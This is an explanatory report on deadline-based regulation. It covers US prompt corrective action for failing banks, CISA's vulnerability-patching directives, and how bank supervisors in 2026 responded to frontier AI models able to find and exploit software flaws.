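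An undercapitalised bank has 45 days to file a capital restoration plan, and the supervisor generally has 60 days to answer. Until the supervisor accepts the plan, the bank may not grow, open a branch or enter a new business without permission. Any company that controls the bank must guarantee the plan, up to 5% of the bank's assets.

If the bank becomes significantly undercapitalised, or fails to file or carry out an acceptable plan, the supervisor must take at least one stronger measure from a list in the law, such as dismissing directors or making the bank shrink (govinfo's *Banks and Banking*). It must order the bank to sell shares or merge, to limit its dealings with affiliates and to cap the interest it pays on deposits, unless it decides that these steps would not help. Senior executives need the supervisor's approval for any bonus or pay rise.

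The supervisor has 90 days to put a critically undercapitalised bank into receivership or conservatorship, in which an outside official takes control. It may take a different action only if the FDIC agrees and the supervisor explains in writing why that would work better. This permission expires after another 90 days unless the supervisor renews it. A bank that is still critically undercapitalised, on average, in the quarter beginning 270 days after it entered the category must go into receivership, unless it is solvent and improving and the heads of the supervisor and the FDIC both certify that it is viable.

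The law therefore uses the capital ratio to trigger the duty and sets a deadline for carrying it out.

### One bank's fall through the categories

Suppose a bank has $1,000 million in assets, $940 million in deposits and $60 million in capital, all of it common equity. Half its assets are government bonds that carry no risk weight. Its loans then start to go bad, and it writes off $10 million to $15 million a quarter. (For simplicity, the ratios below use assets at the end of each quarter, although supervisors normally use averages.)

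| Quarter ending | Capital ($m) | Assets ($m) | Leverage ratio | Total capital ratio | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 September | 60 | 1,000 | 6.0% | 12.0% | Well capitalised |
| 31 December | 45 | 985 | 4.6% | 9.3% | Adequately capitalised |
| 31 March | 35 | 975 | 3.6% | 7.4% | Undercapitalised |
| 30 June | 25 | 965 | 2.6% | 5.4% | Significantly undercapitalised |
| 30 September | 15 | 955 | 1.6% | 3.3% | Critically undercapitalised |

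From December the bank needs the FDIC's permission to accept more brokered deposits, which intermediaries collect from savers looking for high rates. Its March figures are due on 30 April, and the bank then has 45 days to file the plan. If it files on the last day, 14 June, the supervisor has until 13 August to answer. By then the June figures have already moved the bank down to the next category. The figures for the second September are due on 30 October, and the supervisor must normally close the bank by 28 January.

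If the assets are worth their stated value, only the shareholders have lost money. The bank still has $955 million in assets to cover $940 million in deposits, so the insurer can sell the assets and pay every depositor. Congress set the critical threshold above zero to leave such a margin.

### The failures of 2007 to 2010

The margin was far too small in the financial crisis. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) tracked the 569 banks that fell into the three lowest categories between January 2006 and September 2010. Of these, 270 failed, and every failure cost the insurance fund money. At the end of the period, another 223 were still undercapitalised or on the FDIC's list of problem banks, 46 had been absorbed or wound up at little or no cost to the fund, and only 30 had recovered.

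The median loss was 27.7% of the failed bank's assets. At that rate, the bank in the example would cost the fund about $265 million, although its accounts showed $15 million of capital. Part of the difference comes from closing the bank and selling its loans in a bad market, but much of it must be losses that the accounts had not yet recorded.

Another 25 banks failed without entering the process, and their median loss was 29.1%. After adjusting for the banks' financial condition, the GAO estimated that prompt corrective action reduced losses by 1 to 3% of assets, too little to distinguish from chance.

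Capital is a late sign of trouble because it falls only when a bank records a loss. A borrower may miss payments for months before the bank decides how much of the loan is lost. By then, supervisors had usually noticed the trouble. The GAO checked 252 failed banks against supervisors' watch lists and found that 82.5% had been listed in the two years before they failed. The median time from listing to failure was 631 days. By contrast, nearly half the banks that failed after entering the process had been undercapitalised for two quarters or less. Of the 270 banks, 108 skipped the mildest category and entered as significantly or critically undercapitalised.

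Supervisors could have used their other powers during those 631 days, but often did not. Among 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009, half received no other enforcement action until their last 180 days. For later failures, the share fell to about 22%. Congress had required supervisors to act only once a bank's capital ran low, and many waited until then.

### Silicon Valley Bank and the run that came first

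Silicon Valley Bank's capital ratio never fell low enough to trigger corrective action. At the end of 2022 its parent company had a common equity ratio of 12%, above the average for similar banks and nearly twice what a bank needs to count as well capitalised. The bank had bought long-term bonds when interest rates were low, and the bonds lost value as rates rose. Accounting and capital rules let it leave most of those losses out of the ratio until it sold the bonds. In March 2023 it disclosed a $1.8 billion loss, and depositors tried to withdraw more than $42 billion in a day, Banking Dive reports. Even if the ratio had fallen in time to start the 45-day deadline for a plan, that deadline would have been too long to help.

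Examiners had seen other warning signs. The GAO counted 15 findings they issued between 2018 and 2022 about the bank's liquidity (its ability to pay out cash on demand) or its risk management. But in 2020 they thought the bank's stress tests showed ample liquidity, and they did not find "foundational shortcomings" until 2021. A trigger based on their findings might therefore have taken effect more than a year before the bank failed, but probably not much earlier.

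Signature Bank, which failed two days later, also had strong capital. According to the FDIC inspector general's *Material Loss Review*, runs on the two banks helped bring down First Republic, which authorities closed on 1 May at an estimated cost to the fund of $15.6 billion.

### How banks affect their own ratios

Republic First, a Philadelphia bank with about $5.9 billion in assets, shows how much the ratio can depend on accounting. It had classified many of its bonds as "held to maturity", so it did not have to deduct their fall in market value from its earnings. In 2024 the bank decided that it would probably have to sell them. It then had to recognise the losses and became critically undercapitalised, according to FDIC OIG's *Material Loss Review of Republic First Bank* (2024). The bonds had lost value well before the bank reclassified them. Pennsylvania's supervisor closed the bank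 that April, and the failure cost the fund an estimated $667 million.

Other banks have reported wrong figures that made their capital look higher than it was. At a small savings bank that failed in January 2025, examiners found at least $20.7 million of customers' deposits missing from the main financial records. Once the bank recorded them, it was critically undercapitalised, according to Orrick's *FDIC releases audit of causes and response* (2026). Managers at Metropolitan Capital in Chicago, the first American bank to fail in 2026, had scored risky loans too favourably and set aside too little for losses, according to RegReport's *Bad loans led to ‘significant’ losses, and capital corrosion* (2026).

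A trigger cannot take effect until the proxy it relies on reaches the threshold, and the regulated firm often supplies or controls that proxy, such as a capital ratio or the computing power used to train an AI model. The supervisor can also influence the proxy. An examiner who makes a bank write down its loans may start the 90 days to closure, so a supervisor who wants to delay can judge the bank's loans leniently without breaking any deadline.

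Congress wanted some of this influence. FDIC officials told the GAO that banks often hold more capital than the thresholds require, to avoid mandatory sanctions. A bank that does so by selling shares is safer, but it is hard to tell from the ratio whether a bank has raised more capital or only delayed recognizing its losses.

### The case for automatic duties

Supervisors who defended the law in 2011 stressed that it makes forbearance harder. State officials often face strong pressure to keep a local bank open, and the law gives them the authority and a procedure to close it. The process also continues if a bank contests another enforcement order. FDIC staff added that the 90-day limit gives potential buyers time to study a failing bank, which raises bids and reduces the fund's loss.

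Losses might also have been larger without the law. The GAO compared banks that had gone through the process with 25 that had failed without it, but those 25 were subject to the same law and tended to be larger. The comparison cannot show what would have happened if supervisors had been free to keep all 270 insolvent or nearly insolvent banks open, as they did with thrifts in the 1980s. It also leaves out banks that raised capital early and never became undercapitalised. With only 25 banks in the comparison group, the GAO could easily have missed a modest benefit.

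The Federal Reserve and the FDIC objected that the study covered an exceptional period, when troubled banks could hardly raise capital. The GAO replied that a crisis is when the system matters most. Both points are fair, but the law was meant to limit the insurer's losses, most of which come in crises. A joint review by the agencies' inspectors general (Federal Reserve OIG, 2011) found that supervisors had applied the law appropriately and that its reliance on capital had inherent limits.

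The defence works best for the last stage of a bank's decline. The worst abuse of the 1980s was keeping banks open after their capital had visibly gone, and automatic duties make that hard to do. They do much less about the preceding years. One Florida bank received the worst possible rating at every examination after 2009 and lost money for 12 years, but its operating losses did not make it critically undercapitalised until 2020, according to RegReport's *FDIC OIG report* (2021).

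### Proposals for earlier triggers

Congress originally intended section 39 to work more like the GAO's tripwires, with numerical standards for asset quality and earnings so that supervisors would step in before capital fell. In 1994 Congress dropped that requirement and let supervisors decide when to use the section. FDIC officials told the GAO in 2024 that they had used it to escalate a concern only three times since January 2018.

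In 2011 the GAO recommended that supervisors consider additional triggers. It had tested several indicators and found that bad loans, scarce liquid assets and lending concentrated in a few sectors all gave one to two years' warning. Of the 28 specialists who answered its question about an asset-quality trigger, 26 thought such a trigger would make the law more effective. *Fixing prompt corrective action* (Kupiec, 2016) recommended the nonperforming asset coverage ratio as an early warning that depositors could also use. The ratio compares a bank's bad assets with its capital and reserves.

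Earlier triggers produce more false alarms. In early 2008 the GAO's model estimated an average 20% chance of failure within a year for banks that later failed without tripping the capital trigger, compared with 3% for healthy banks. The difference is useful, but if the estimate was accurate, four out of five banks with a 20% score would survive the year. Supervisors could reasonably demand a plan from all five, but not close them. The FDIC also argued that the next crisis may have different causes from the last. In the 1990s supervisors had failed to devise a reliable measure of concentrated lending.

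The agencies set up a working group, which decided not to ask Congress for new triggers. Federal Reserve officials later admitted to the GAO that they had not carefully considered the advantages and disadvantages.

Congress had meanwhile ordered the Federal Reserve to write rules by January 2012 for early intervention at large bank holding companies, using forward-looking measures as well as capital. The GAO reported in November 2024 that the Federal Reserve had proposed the rules in 2012 but never finished them. Officials said that other rules already served much of the same purpose. They also feared that a bank facing penalties for low liquidity would hoard cash in a crisis, and that traders might push a market indicator past its threshold if they knew what action it would trigger. These are good reasons to be careful with triggers based on liquidity or market prices. They apply less to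 a trigger based on overdue loans, though a bank could disguise some of those loans by renewing them.

Supervisors raised some of the capital thresholds after the crisis. A bank now needs tier 1 capital of 6% to be adequately capitalised, up from 4%, and must also meet the common equity test. The threshold for the critical category is still 2%. Supervisors may treat an unsafe bank as one category lower, but they may not move it into the critical category this way, so only a fall in capital starts the 90-day period for closing a bank. In March 2024 the GAO asked Congress to require triggers other than capital, but GAO records show that Congress had not acted by February 2026. In August 2026 the Federal Reserve was still reviewing when its examiners should escalate a concern.

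## Software patching: a clock that starts with each vulnerability

American bank supervisors calculate a bank's capital ratio each quarter and must act when it falls below a threshold. The agency that oversees computer security for the civilian US government uses a trigger that is met far more often. Each flaw in a department's software can start its own deadline, some as short as three days, and thousands can run at once.

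A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone do what its maker did not intend, such as reading files without a password. An exploit is a program or technique that takes advantage of the flaw, and a patch is an update that removes it. A patch protects everyone who installs it, but attackers can work backwards from a published patch to the flaw and build an exploit for machines that still lack the update, according to the Election Assistance Commission's *Windows Critical Update FAQ* (2025).

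Attackers exploit few vulnerabilities, but they exploit those quickly. According to the guidance accompanying CISA's 2021 directive *BOD 22-01*, they have exploited less than 4% of all publicly catalogued vulnerabilities. They exploited 42% of those on the day of disclosure, half within two days and 75% within 28 days. An organisation that took four weeks to patch everything would finish after attackers had started using three-quarters of the vulnerabilities they exploit, and would have spent most of its effort on ones that nobody used.

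### The directives of 2019 and 2021

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, issues binding operational directives, which civilian federal agencies must follow by law. The directives do not cover military or intelligence systems, and they do not bind private firms, though bank supervisors also pressed for faster patching in 2026.

In April 2019, CISA's *BOD 19-02* gave agencies 15 days to fix "critical" vulnerabilities on internet-accessible systems and 30 days to fix those rated "high". The clock started when CISA's scanners first detected the flaw, even if the agency heard about it later. An agency that missed the deadline had three working days to submit a plan that explained the obstacle, any temporary protection and when it expected to finish. CISA could also take the matter to the agency's senior officials. Its scanners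 kept checking for the flaw, so CISA did not have to rely on an agency's word that it had been fixed.

But the ratings were a poor guide to urgency. They reflected how much harm a flaw could do and how easily someone could exploit it, but not whether anyone was doing so. Attackers often combine several flaws with modest ratings, using one to get into a network and another to gain more control. The 2019 directive also did not cover machines inside the network.

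CISA therefore started a list of known exploited vulnerabilities in November 2021. It adds a flaw to the list if the flaw has an official identification number and a clear fix, and if reliable evidence shows that attackers have used it. Agencies had two weeks to fix each listed flaw anywhere in their systems, or six months if the flaw was numbered before 2021, much as European banks had more time to update old outsourcing contracts. CISA granted no waivers, and an agency that could not patch a machine in time had to remove it from the network.

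Federal agencies fixed more than 12 million instances of listed flaws in about two years under this rule, and the number of listed flaws left exposed for 45 days or more fell by 72%, according to CISA figures reported by SecurityWeek. The figures do not show how many flaws agencies would have fixed without the directive.

### Four questions and five time limits

The two-week limit applied equally to a flaw on a public website and one on an isolated machine. On 10 June 2026, CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) replaced both earlier directives with limits that depend on four questions: whether outsiders can reach the machine over a public network, whether the flaw is on CISA's list, whether attackers can automate every step from finding targets to breaking in, and whether they would gain total or partial control. CISA answers the last three, and each agency must answer the first itself.

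The full set of limits appears in CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*, a guide from a security centre at Carnegie Mellon University:

| Publicly exposed | Automatable | Control gained | Limit if not on CISA's list | Limit if on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Partial | Next upgrade | 14 days |
| No | No | Total | Next upgrade | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Partial | 60 days | 14 days |
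| No | Yes | Total | 60 days | 3 days, plus check |
| Yes | No | Partial | 60 days | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Total | 14 days | 3 days, plus check |
| Yes | Yes | Partial | 14 days | 3 days |
| Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days | 3 days, plus check |

The "check" is a forensic triage, in which the agency looks for signs that an attacker has already broken in. A patch fixes the vulnerability but does not remove an attacker who exploited it earlier.

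Some accounts of the directive oversimplify these limits. The security company Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026) puts every listed flaw that gives total control in the three-day group, but an agency has 14 days if the machine is internal and attackers cannot automate the attack. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* reports that the limit depends on how many of the four criteria a flaw meets, but it also depends on which ones. For example, two flaws that each meet two criteria can have different limits. A listed flaw on an exposed machine is due in 14 days, while an unlisted flaw that is automatable and gives total control of an internal machine is due in 60. Known exploitation matters most, since listing alone is enough for a 14-day limit, while total control alone sets no deadline.

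Suppose an agency's staff log in from home through a gateway that faces the internet. Attackers have a script that finds such gateways and uses a flaw to take them over completely, and CISA adds the flaw to its list at nine on Monday morning. The flaw meets all four criteria, so the agency has three days to patch the gateway and check it for intruders. According to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, CISA's guidance recommends deciding within two hours whether a check is necessary. Over the rest of the first day, staff should copy evidence from the machine's memory before they patch it, because switching the machine off would erase the evidence. They should analyse the evidence on the second day and deliver a report by nine on Thursday.

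Suppose the agency also has a document converter on an internal server. The converter has a flaw that an attacker already inside the network could exploit manually to read a few files, but nobody is known to have done so. This flaw meets none of the criteria, so the agency can leave it until the server's next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild, which could be years away.

The time limits can change when the facts about a flaw or a machine change. If CISA later lists the converter flaw, the agency will have 14 days to fix it. An agency can sometimes gain time by taking a machine off the public internet, but not for the gateway, because a listed, automatable flaw that gives total control must be fixed within three days even on an internal machine.

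### Why CISA acted in June

CISA gave AI as one of its reasons, writing in its announcement that attackers' use of AI "may further narrow" the time between a patch's release and exploitation of the vulnerability it fixes (CISA, 2026). Two CISA officials were more definite in a blog post quoted by CyberScoop, writing that AI was "vastly increasing the pace" at which people discover vulnerabilities. If both trends hold, agencies will have more vulnerabilities to fix and less time to fix each one.

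President Trump had signed an executive order on AI eight days earlier, on 2 June. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave CISA 30 days to issue directives to speed up the defence of civilian government systems. It also directed the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators to find vulnerabilities and coordinate patches. CISA had probably done most of the work on its directive before the order, since it had already discussed the new limits with some agencies.

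Agencies had to revise their policies immediately and their procedures within 60 days. The new time limits become binding after 180 days, on 7 December 2026. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for government use, made its revised patching rules mandatory from the same date. The directive combines a fixed deadline for building a faster patching process with separate deadlines for fixing individual vulnerabilities.

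### Whether three days is feasible

Most organisations are far slower than the new limits require. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organisations fully fixed only 26% of the vulnerabilities on CISA's list in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time to fix one completely rose from 32 days to 43. These figures cover more than 13,000 organisations, according to CyberScoop. CISA has no power over most of them, and federal agencies may do better.

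The slowdown seems to come from more work rather than less effort. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, analysed data that the security company Qualys supplied to Verizon, counting each listed flaw on each machine as one instance. Instances rose from 68.7 million to 527.3 million in four years. Organisations closed more of them in 2025 than ever before, and the median time from detection to closure stayed at nine days. But 35% were still open four weeks after CISA listed the flaw, up from 27% a year earlier. The nine-day median is probably compatible with Verizon's 43 days, because an organisation can patch most of its machines quickly and take weeks to reach the last few.

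Abbasi concludes that more staff and better tools cannot close the gap while people have to approve each step. He recommends automated patching, which Qualys sells, but the company's figures suggest that a shorter limit for every flaw would mostly have led to more missed deadlines.

CISA requires fast fixes for only a few flaws. Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, told reporters that when CISA analysed one large agency, 1% of vulnerabilities fell into the three-day group and 60% could wait for the next upgrade. He expected the deferrals to free up time for the urgent work. One agency is weak evidence for a rule that binds more than a hundred. Even 1% can be a lot of work, since an agency with 200,000 open instances would have 2,000 to fix in three days. Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's list, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent and doubts that so many agencies can meet them.

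The deferrals may also free less time than one would expect from the 60% figure. Every deferred flaw is unlisted and on an internal machine, and neither earlier directive set a deadline for such flaws. An agency saves time by deferring them only if its own policy required it to fix them sooner. CISA had encouraged agencies to adopt such policies, so some probably will save time. The new directive adds a 60-day limit for unlisted internal flaws that attackers can exploit automatically. The main earlier CISA deadline it relaxes is for unlisted flaws on exposed machines, where the flaw gives an attacker only partial control and is hard to exploit automatically. Agencies had 15 days to fix these flaws if they were rated critical and 30 if they were rated high, and now have 60.

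### Missing patches, bad patches and late listings

A three-day deadline does not help an agency if the software's maker has not yet produced a patch. Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* calculates that attackers now exploit flaws an average of seven days before a patch exists. It tracked 52 prominent flaws that attackers exploited, half of them before disclosure. Because the sample consists of flaws that became notorious, it exaggerates how often this happens, but those flaws also do much of the damage.

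CISA partly avoids the problem by listing a flaw only once there is a clear remedy. This spares agencies an impossible deadline, but the list can omit a flaw when it is most dangerous, while attackers are using it and nobody can repair it. Under the 2021 rule, CISA expected agencies to disconnect machines they could not patch, which works for a spare server but could shut down a benefits system. Lawyers at Wiley Rein, in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), called the new limits "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" and objected that the guidance did not address flaws without a patch. CISA asks agencies that have severe difficulty with a particular patch to contact it.

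An agency that patches in a hurry may also break its own system. CISA says it will take a flaw off the list if the patch causes a serious unforeseen problem that is worse than the flaw, and put the flaw back once the maker has corrected the patch. This protects agencies that have not yet installed the update, but only after the patch has failed elsewhere. The small size of the three-day group protects agencies better, because it leaves them time to test most other patches in their normal cycle.

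The list can also lag behind attackers. CISA adds a flaw within 24 hours of learning that someone has exploited it, but it may not learn of the first attack for some time. Garrity reports in *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA's Accelerated Remediation Timelines* that evidence of exploitation is often available days, months or years before CISA lists a flaw. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which publishes a rival list and sells more detailed information about exploits.

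The 2026 directive deals with this better than its predecessor because a deadline can now apply before an attack occurs. An agency must patch a flaw that CISA has not listed within three days if attackers can automate the exploit and gain total control of an exposed machine. If CISA later lists the flaw, the agency must also check for intruders who may have got in before the patch.

That early protection depends on good information about each flaw, which agencies do not always have. CISA promises to publish its three answers for every numbered vulnerability, but Garrity found that its ratings covered only 45.8% of them when the directive came out. For the rest, agencies must judge themselves how easily an attack could be automated and how much control it would give the attacker. Like a weak bank valuing its own loans, an overworked team has reason to judge leniently.

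Agencies also decide whether a machine counts as exposed, though here CISA can check their answers against its own scans. It requires them to tag exposed machines continuously and to confirm their internet addresses every quarter. Unrecorded machines are harder to deal with, because a deadline has no effect on a machine that its owner has forgotten. ComplianceHub.Wiki, writing about old flaws that CISA listed in August 2026, argues that the flaws survived because the affected systems were missing from their owners' inventories.

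### A fixed rule with moving deadlines

CISA did not have to predict how many flaws AI would uncover or when attacks would increase. If attackers start using more flaws, CISA lists more of them, and the shorter limits apply to those flaws without a new directive. Agencies also have little room to postpone urgent work, as some firms do when they have years to comply. But unlike banks, which finished their year 2000 repairs, agencies can never finish the work, and the rule sets a deadline for each flaw without limiting how many arrive in the same week.

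The time limits do not adjust by themselves, and each change has required a new directive. In 2015, CISA's predecessor gave agencies 30 days to fix critical flaws. CISA cut that to 15 days in 2019 and to three days for the most urgent cases in 2026. If attackers routinely need only hours, even three days will be too long. Minimus' *Understanding CISA BOD 26-04* reports that CISA has committed to reviewing the results regularly and updating the directive, which should shorten the wait for the next change.

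Better AI models could also change the answer to the automation question. A flaw counts as automatable if attackers can reliably automate the whole sequence from reconnaissance to exploitation, and an AI agent may be able to do this for flaws that once needed a skilled person. If the answer became "yes" for every flaw, the document converter's patch would be due in 60 days, and no flaw could wait for an upgrade. Deadlines for many exposed machines would shorten from 60 days to 14, or from 14 to three. The shorter deadlines would be a correct response to a greater danger, but agencies would lose the spare time that was supposed to make the three-day limit achievable.

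## Frontier AI and bank cyber defences: what supervisors asked for in 2026

CISA's patching rule binds only civilian federal agencies, so bank supervisors had to decide for themselves how quickly banks should respond to AI models that find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview made the question urgent. In April 2026 it became the first model to take over a small, weakly defended test network run by the UK AI Security Institute. That month, Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey said Mythos posed major cybersecurity risks, according to Insurance Journal's *UK Firms Should Take Steps to Limit Risks From Frontier AI Models* (2026).

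Banks had always faced some skilled attackers, but they were few and worked slowly, so a flaw in an obscure internal program could stay open for months without anyone finding it. In a joint statement in May, the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury judged that the latest AI models already exceeded a skilled practitioner's abilities and worked faster and more cheaply. If they were right, banks could no longer rely on a shortage of skilled attackers to protect neglected systems.

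Supervisors reacted quickly by their usual standards. Australia's APRA wrote to its firms on 30 April, and by the end of May the ECB was urging banks to speed up technology fixes (Pape, 2026, *ECB tells banks to speed tech fixes as AI shrinks the clock*). The ECB set a deadline on 7 July, but the first document it required from banks was due at least six months after Mythos appeared.

### The ECB's letter of 7 July

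Buch, who chairs the ECB's Supervisory Board, gave the chief executives of the largest euro-area banks 116 days to submit an action plan. For the short term, she told banks to find and patch flaws faster, watch their networks more closely, and check whether their technology suppliers could cope with the new threat. Banks were to start with systems exposed to the internet. An annex suggests that banks add faster emergency repairs to their supplier contracts and check whether they have enough money and staff to patch more often.

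The letter also covers structural work that takes longer. Banks should replace systems that their makers no longer support, or find other ways to protect those they cannot replace. They should also divide their networks so that an intruder in one part cannot easily reach the rest and rehearse recovery from attacks that hit many systems or a shared supplier. Buch advised banks to assume that attackers will get through their outer defences. That advice should remain useful as AI models improve, because a bank that can contain an intruder and restore its systems depends less on patching every flaw in time.

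The ECB added no rules to those in DORA, and the actions in the annex were suggestions, so a bank could propose others. Buch described the threat as a long-term shift rather than a risk tied to a single tool, and she named no AI model. Germany's BaFin, by contrast, named Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Microsoft's MDASH in its warnings, according to A&O Shearman's *ECB requires significant institutions to address AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*.

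The ECB left out the names, which kept its demand from looking dated after the next release. But it also tied nothing in the letter to a measured level of ability, so the plan was due on 31 October however much attackers' tools improved during the summer.

### A date for the plan only

The October deadline applied to the plan, and each bank proposed its own dates for the measures in it. A bank could therefore meet the deadline without having patched any more machines. Its joint supervisory team, the group of ECB and national officials who oversee it, would then discuss the plan with the bank and monitor progress.

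The ECB would have struggled to choose a common date for the structural work. Suppose one bank has just replaced its main payment system, while another still runs payments on unsupported software that will take two years to replace. A deadline of December 2027 would be far too generous for the first bank and impossible for the second. The ECB could not set sensible dates until it knew each bank's position, and asking for plans was a reasonable way to find out. The timing probably helped too, since many banks settle the next year's budget in the autumn.

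Because all the plans were due together, the ECB could also compare them. If most banks intend to replace a certain kind of old system within a year and one bank asks for three, its supervisors can ask why. Buch promised that the ECB would make this comparison and share the conclusions with banks. The comparison will be less useful if most banks have chosen later dates than they need, because a slow bank will then look normal.

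The ECB's request for climate risk plans achieved little until it added dates and threatened penalties, and the same could happen with cyber risk. Banks have more reason to act on cyber risk without being pushed, since a successful attack can stop their business within hours. But managers may still postpone repairs in favour of new products, which are more visible, and the letter sets no penalty for distant dates.

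The letter is weakest on problems the ECB already knew about. Buch told banks to address "without delay" the open findings from inspections, targeted reviews and a 2024 stress test of their cyber defences, but she set no common deadline. The phrase gives old findings higher priority, but two supervisors could easily disagree about whether a bank that takes four months has delayed. The GAO criticised American supervisors for similarly vague wording in 1998.

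Yet the ECB was better placed to set dates for fixing these weaknesses than for anything else in the letter. It knew which banks had which weaknesses and had often discussed the repairs with them. It could, for example, have required banks to close all serious findings on internet-facing systems by the end of the year, with exceptions for banks that showed why they needed longer.

### What the ECB had learned by December

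On 9 November the ECB told euro-area finance ministers that it was assessing the plans and would share good practices with the industry (ECB's *Written overview for the exchange of views* (2026)). Buch gave much the same account on 7 December, according to EconoTimes' *ECB Reviews Euro-Area Banks' Plans for Frontier AI Cyber Risks* (2026). The ECB had not yet published any findings from this assessment, so outsiders could not tell how many banks had filed on time or how far ahead they had set their own dates.

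Five months after the letter, banks still did not know whether the ECB considered their plans adequate, though it had had only five weeks to read and compare plans from all the large banks. A cautious bank might delay expensive work until it heard back, even though the letter told banks to take immediate measures.

The ECB's annual review of banks, published in November, found cyber and IT deficiencies at 92% of lenders, and nearly three-quarters received poor supervisory scores (Walker, 2026, *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks*). These results give some indication of how much work there was, but they appeared less than three weeks after the plans were due, so they show almost nothing about whether the plans worked.

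They do show that the ECB could not concentrate on a few lagging banks. The 92% figure is hard to interpret on its own because a deficiency may be minor, but the scores suggest that many were not.

The ECB (2026) made operational resilience one of its priorities but kept capital requirements broadly stable for 2027, despite widespread cyber weaknesses. A general increase would not have fixed those weaknesses directly, though it might have given shareholders a reason to press for repairs.

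EconoTimes reports that technology providers were involved in about 20% of major cyber incidents at euro-area banks, and that many of those providers are based outside the EU. A bank may therefore be unable to guarantee the dates in its plan that depend on its providers.

### Postponing other work

Many of the bank staff who would write and carry out the plans also answer supervisors' questions, so the ECB moved its annual IT risk questionnaire from September 2026 to February 2027. Buch also offered to consider changing inspections and other reviews case by case. The changes could also cover repairs that supervisors had requested earlier, if those repairs were outside the priority areas and would occupy many of the bank's technology risk staff.

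Postponing the questionnaire was probably the right decision. Filling it in doesn't make systems safer, and the five-month delay gives security staff more time during the weeks when they need it most. However, the questionnaire gathers information from every bank, and answers in September would have helped ECB supervisors check the claims in the October plans. The February answers will arrive a little over three months after the plans, so supervisors can use them as an early test of whether anything has changed.

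Postponing repairs is riskier because a weakness that looks unrelated to AI-enabled attacks may be the one an attacker uses, and a bank has an incentive to describe inconvenient repairs as unrelated. The ECB decides case by case, so it can refuse requests to postpone them, but each decision takes up supervisors' time.

Banks can also free staff for security work without a supervisor's permission. In early December HSBC paused non-mandatory system changes so that its technology teams could concentrate on security, EconoTimes reports, citing warnings about both AI and encryption. Making fewer changes also lowers the risk of breaking something while staff install urgent patches. But too broad a freeze could delay the structural work that would protect a bank best, such as replacing old systems.

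### Authorities that set no common date

The other European, British and Australian authorities described the danger in similar terms but set no common deadline for plans or repairs.

| Authority | Date in 2026 | Addressed to | What was due |
|---|---|---|---|
| APRA | 30 April | Australian banks, insurers and pension funds | No common date; enforcement possible |
| ASIC, Australia's markets and conduct regulator | 8 May | All its licensees and market participants | No common date |
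| Bank of England, FCA and Treasury | 15 May | Regulated firms and market infrastructure | No common date; no new expectations |
| ESRB | 25 June, published 7 July | Authorities across the EU financial system | No common date |
| ECB | 7 July | Largest euro-area banks | Action plan by 31 October |
| European Supervisory Authorities | 31 July | Financial firms generally | No common date; no additional requirements |

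The British statement covers much the same ground as the ECB's letter. It says firms should be able to sort and fix flaws faster and more often, with automation where appropriate. They should also know which outside software runs in their networks and be ready to restore services quickly. The FCA and its partners also told firms to consider whether they had suitable insurance. A note at the end says the statement is meant to reinforce existing messages, not to add expectations.

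Britain needed a new deadline less than the euro area did. British banks already had to stay within their limits for disruption in severe but plausible circumstances, so if AI makes a severe attack more plausible, they have to prepare for it. The British authorities could therefore rely on an existing rule that required a result, while the ECB was asking banks for a plan. But each bank has to recognise on its own that circumstances have changed, and its supervisor may learn only after an attack that the bank failed to do so.

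The Australian letter was blunter. APRA (2026) said it would take stronger supervisory action, and where appropriate pursue enforcement, against firms that failed to manage AI risks properly. It based the letter on a close review of selected large banks, insurers and pension funds in late 2025. Firms were already using AI to find weaknesses but had trouble fixing them as quickly, and they did not consistently install patches and correct settings soon enough to keep up with the faster threat. Boards often relied on vendors' presentations without examining the main risks.

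APRA did this work before Mythos appeared, and most of the letter concerns firms' own use of AI, from software development to insurance claims. The paragraph on Mythos covers what other people might do to the firms with AI. The letter shows that the evidence behind a supervisor's demand can go out of date while the supervisor is preparing the demand, though APRA mentioned the new threat within weeks.

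ASIC (2026) followed on 8 May by calling on all its licensees to strengthen their defences urgently. APRA and ASIC then held nine roundtables with the industry, and on 27 August they published their conclusions with a checklist for boards and executives. By then, APRA (2026) and ASIC were urging firms to move from awareness of the risk to decisive action. Their paper *Resilience at Frontier AI Speed* calls frontier AI a "real and present risk" to Australia's financial system.

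The August message came 119 days after APRA's letter, almost exactly as long as the ECB gave its banks to produce plans. The authorities still had to urge firms to act, which suggests that many were still only discussing the problem after a call that threatened enforcement but set no deadline. This is weak evidence, because supervisors often urge more action from firms that are already doing a good deal, and neither authority measured how much work firms had done since April. If APRA had required plans by a set date, it would at least have had a document from each firm to examine.

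An advantage of the roundtables was that firms could learn from each other before they committed to a plan. ASIC found that more advanced firms were willing to share practical lessons with less mature ones. The ECB will share its lessons after banks have written their plans.

In Europe, the three ESAs' *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks* (2026) set no date, largely because it covered firms of many kinds and sizes. The authorities said a one-size-fits-all approach would be neither proportionate nor efficient. Their annex therefore gives ranges of practice, in which a small firm might start with automated scans for known flaws and a large one might move towards continuous, AI-driven scanning. The authorities repeated the ECB's call to fix open findings without delay, and noted that national supervisors might set their own expectations.

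The ESAs have also begun asking critical technology providers, which include Amazon, Google and Microsoft, how they are managing the new threats. The ESAs expect to examine the providers' preparedness during 2027. Banks therefore had to include suppliers in plans due in October 2026, before European authorities had finished examining the suppliers on which many of those plans depend.

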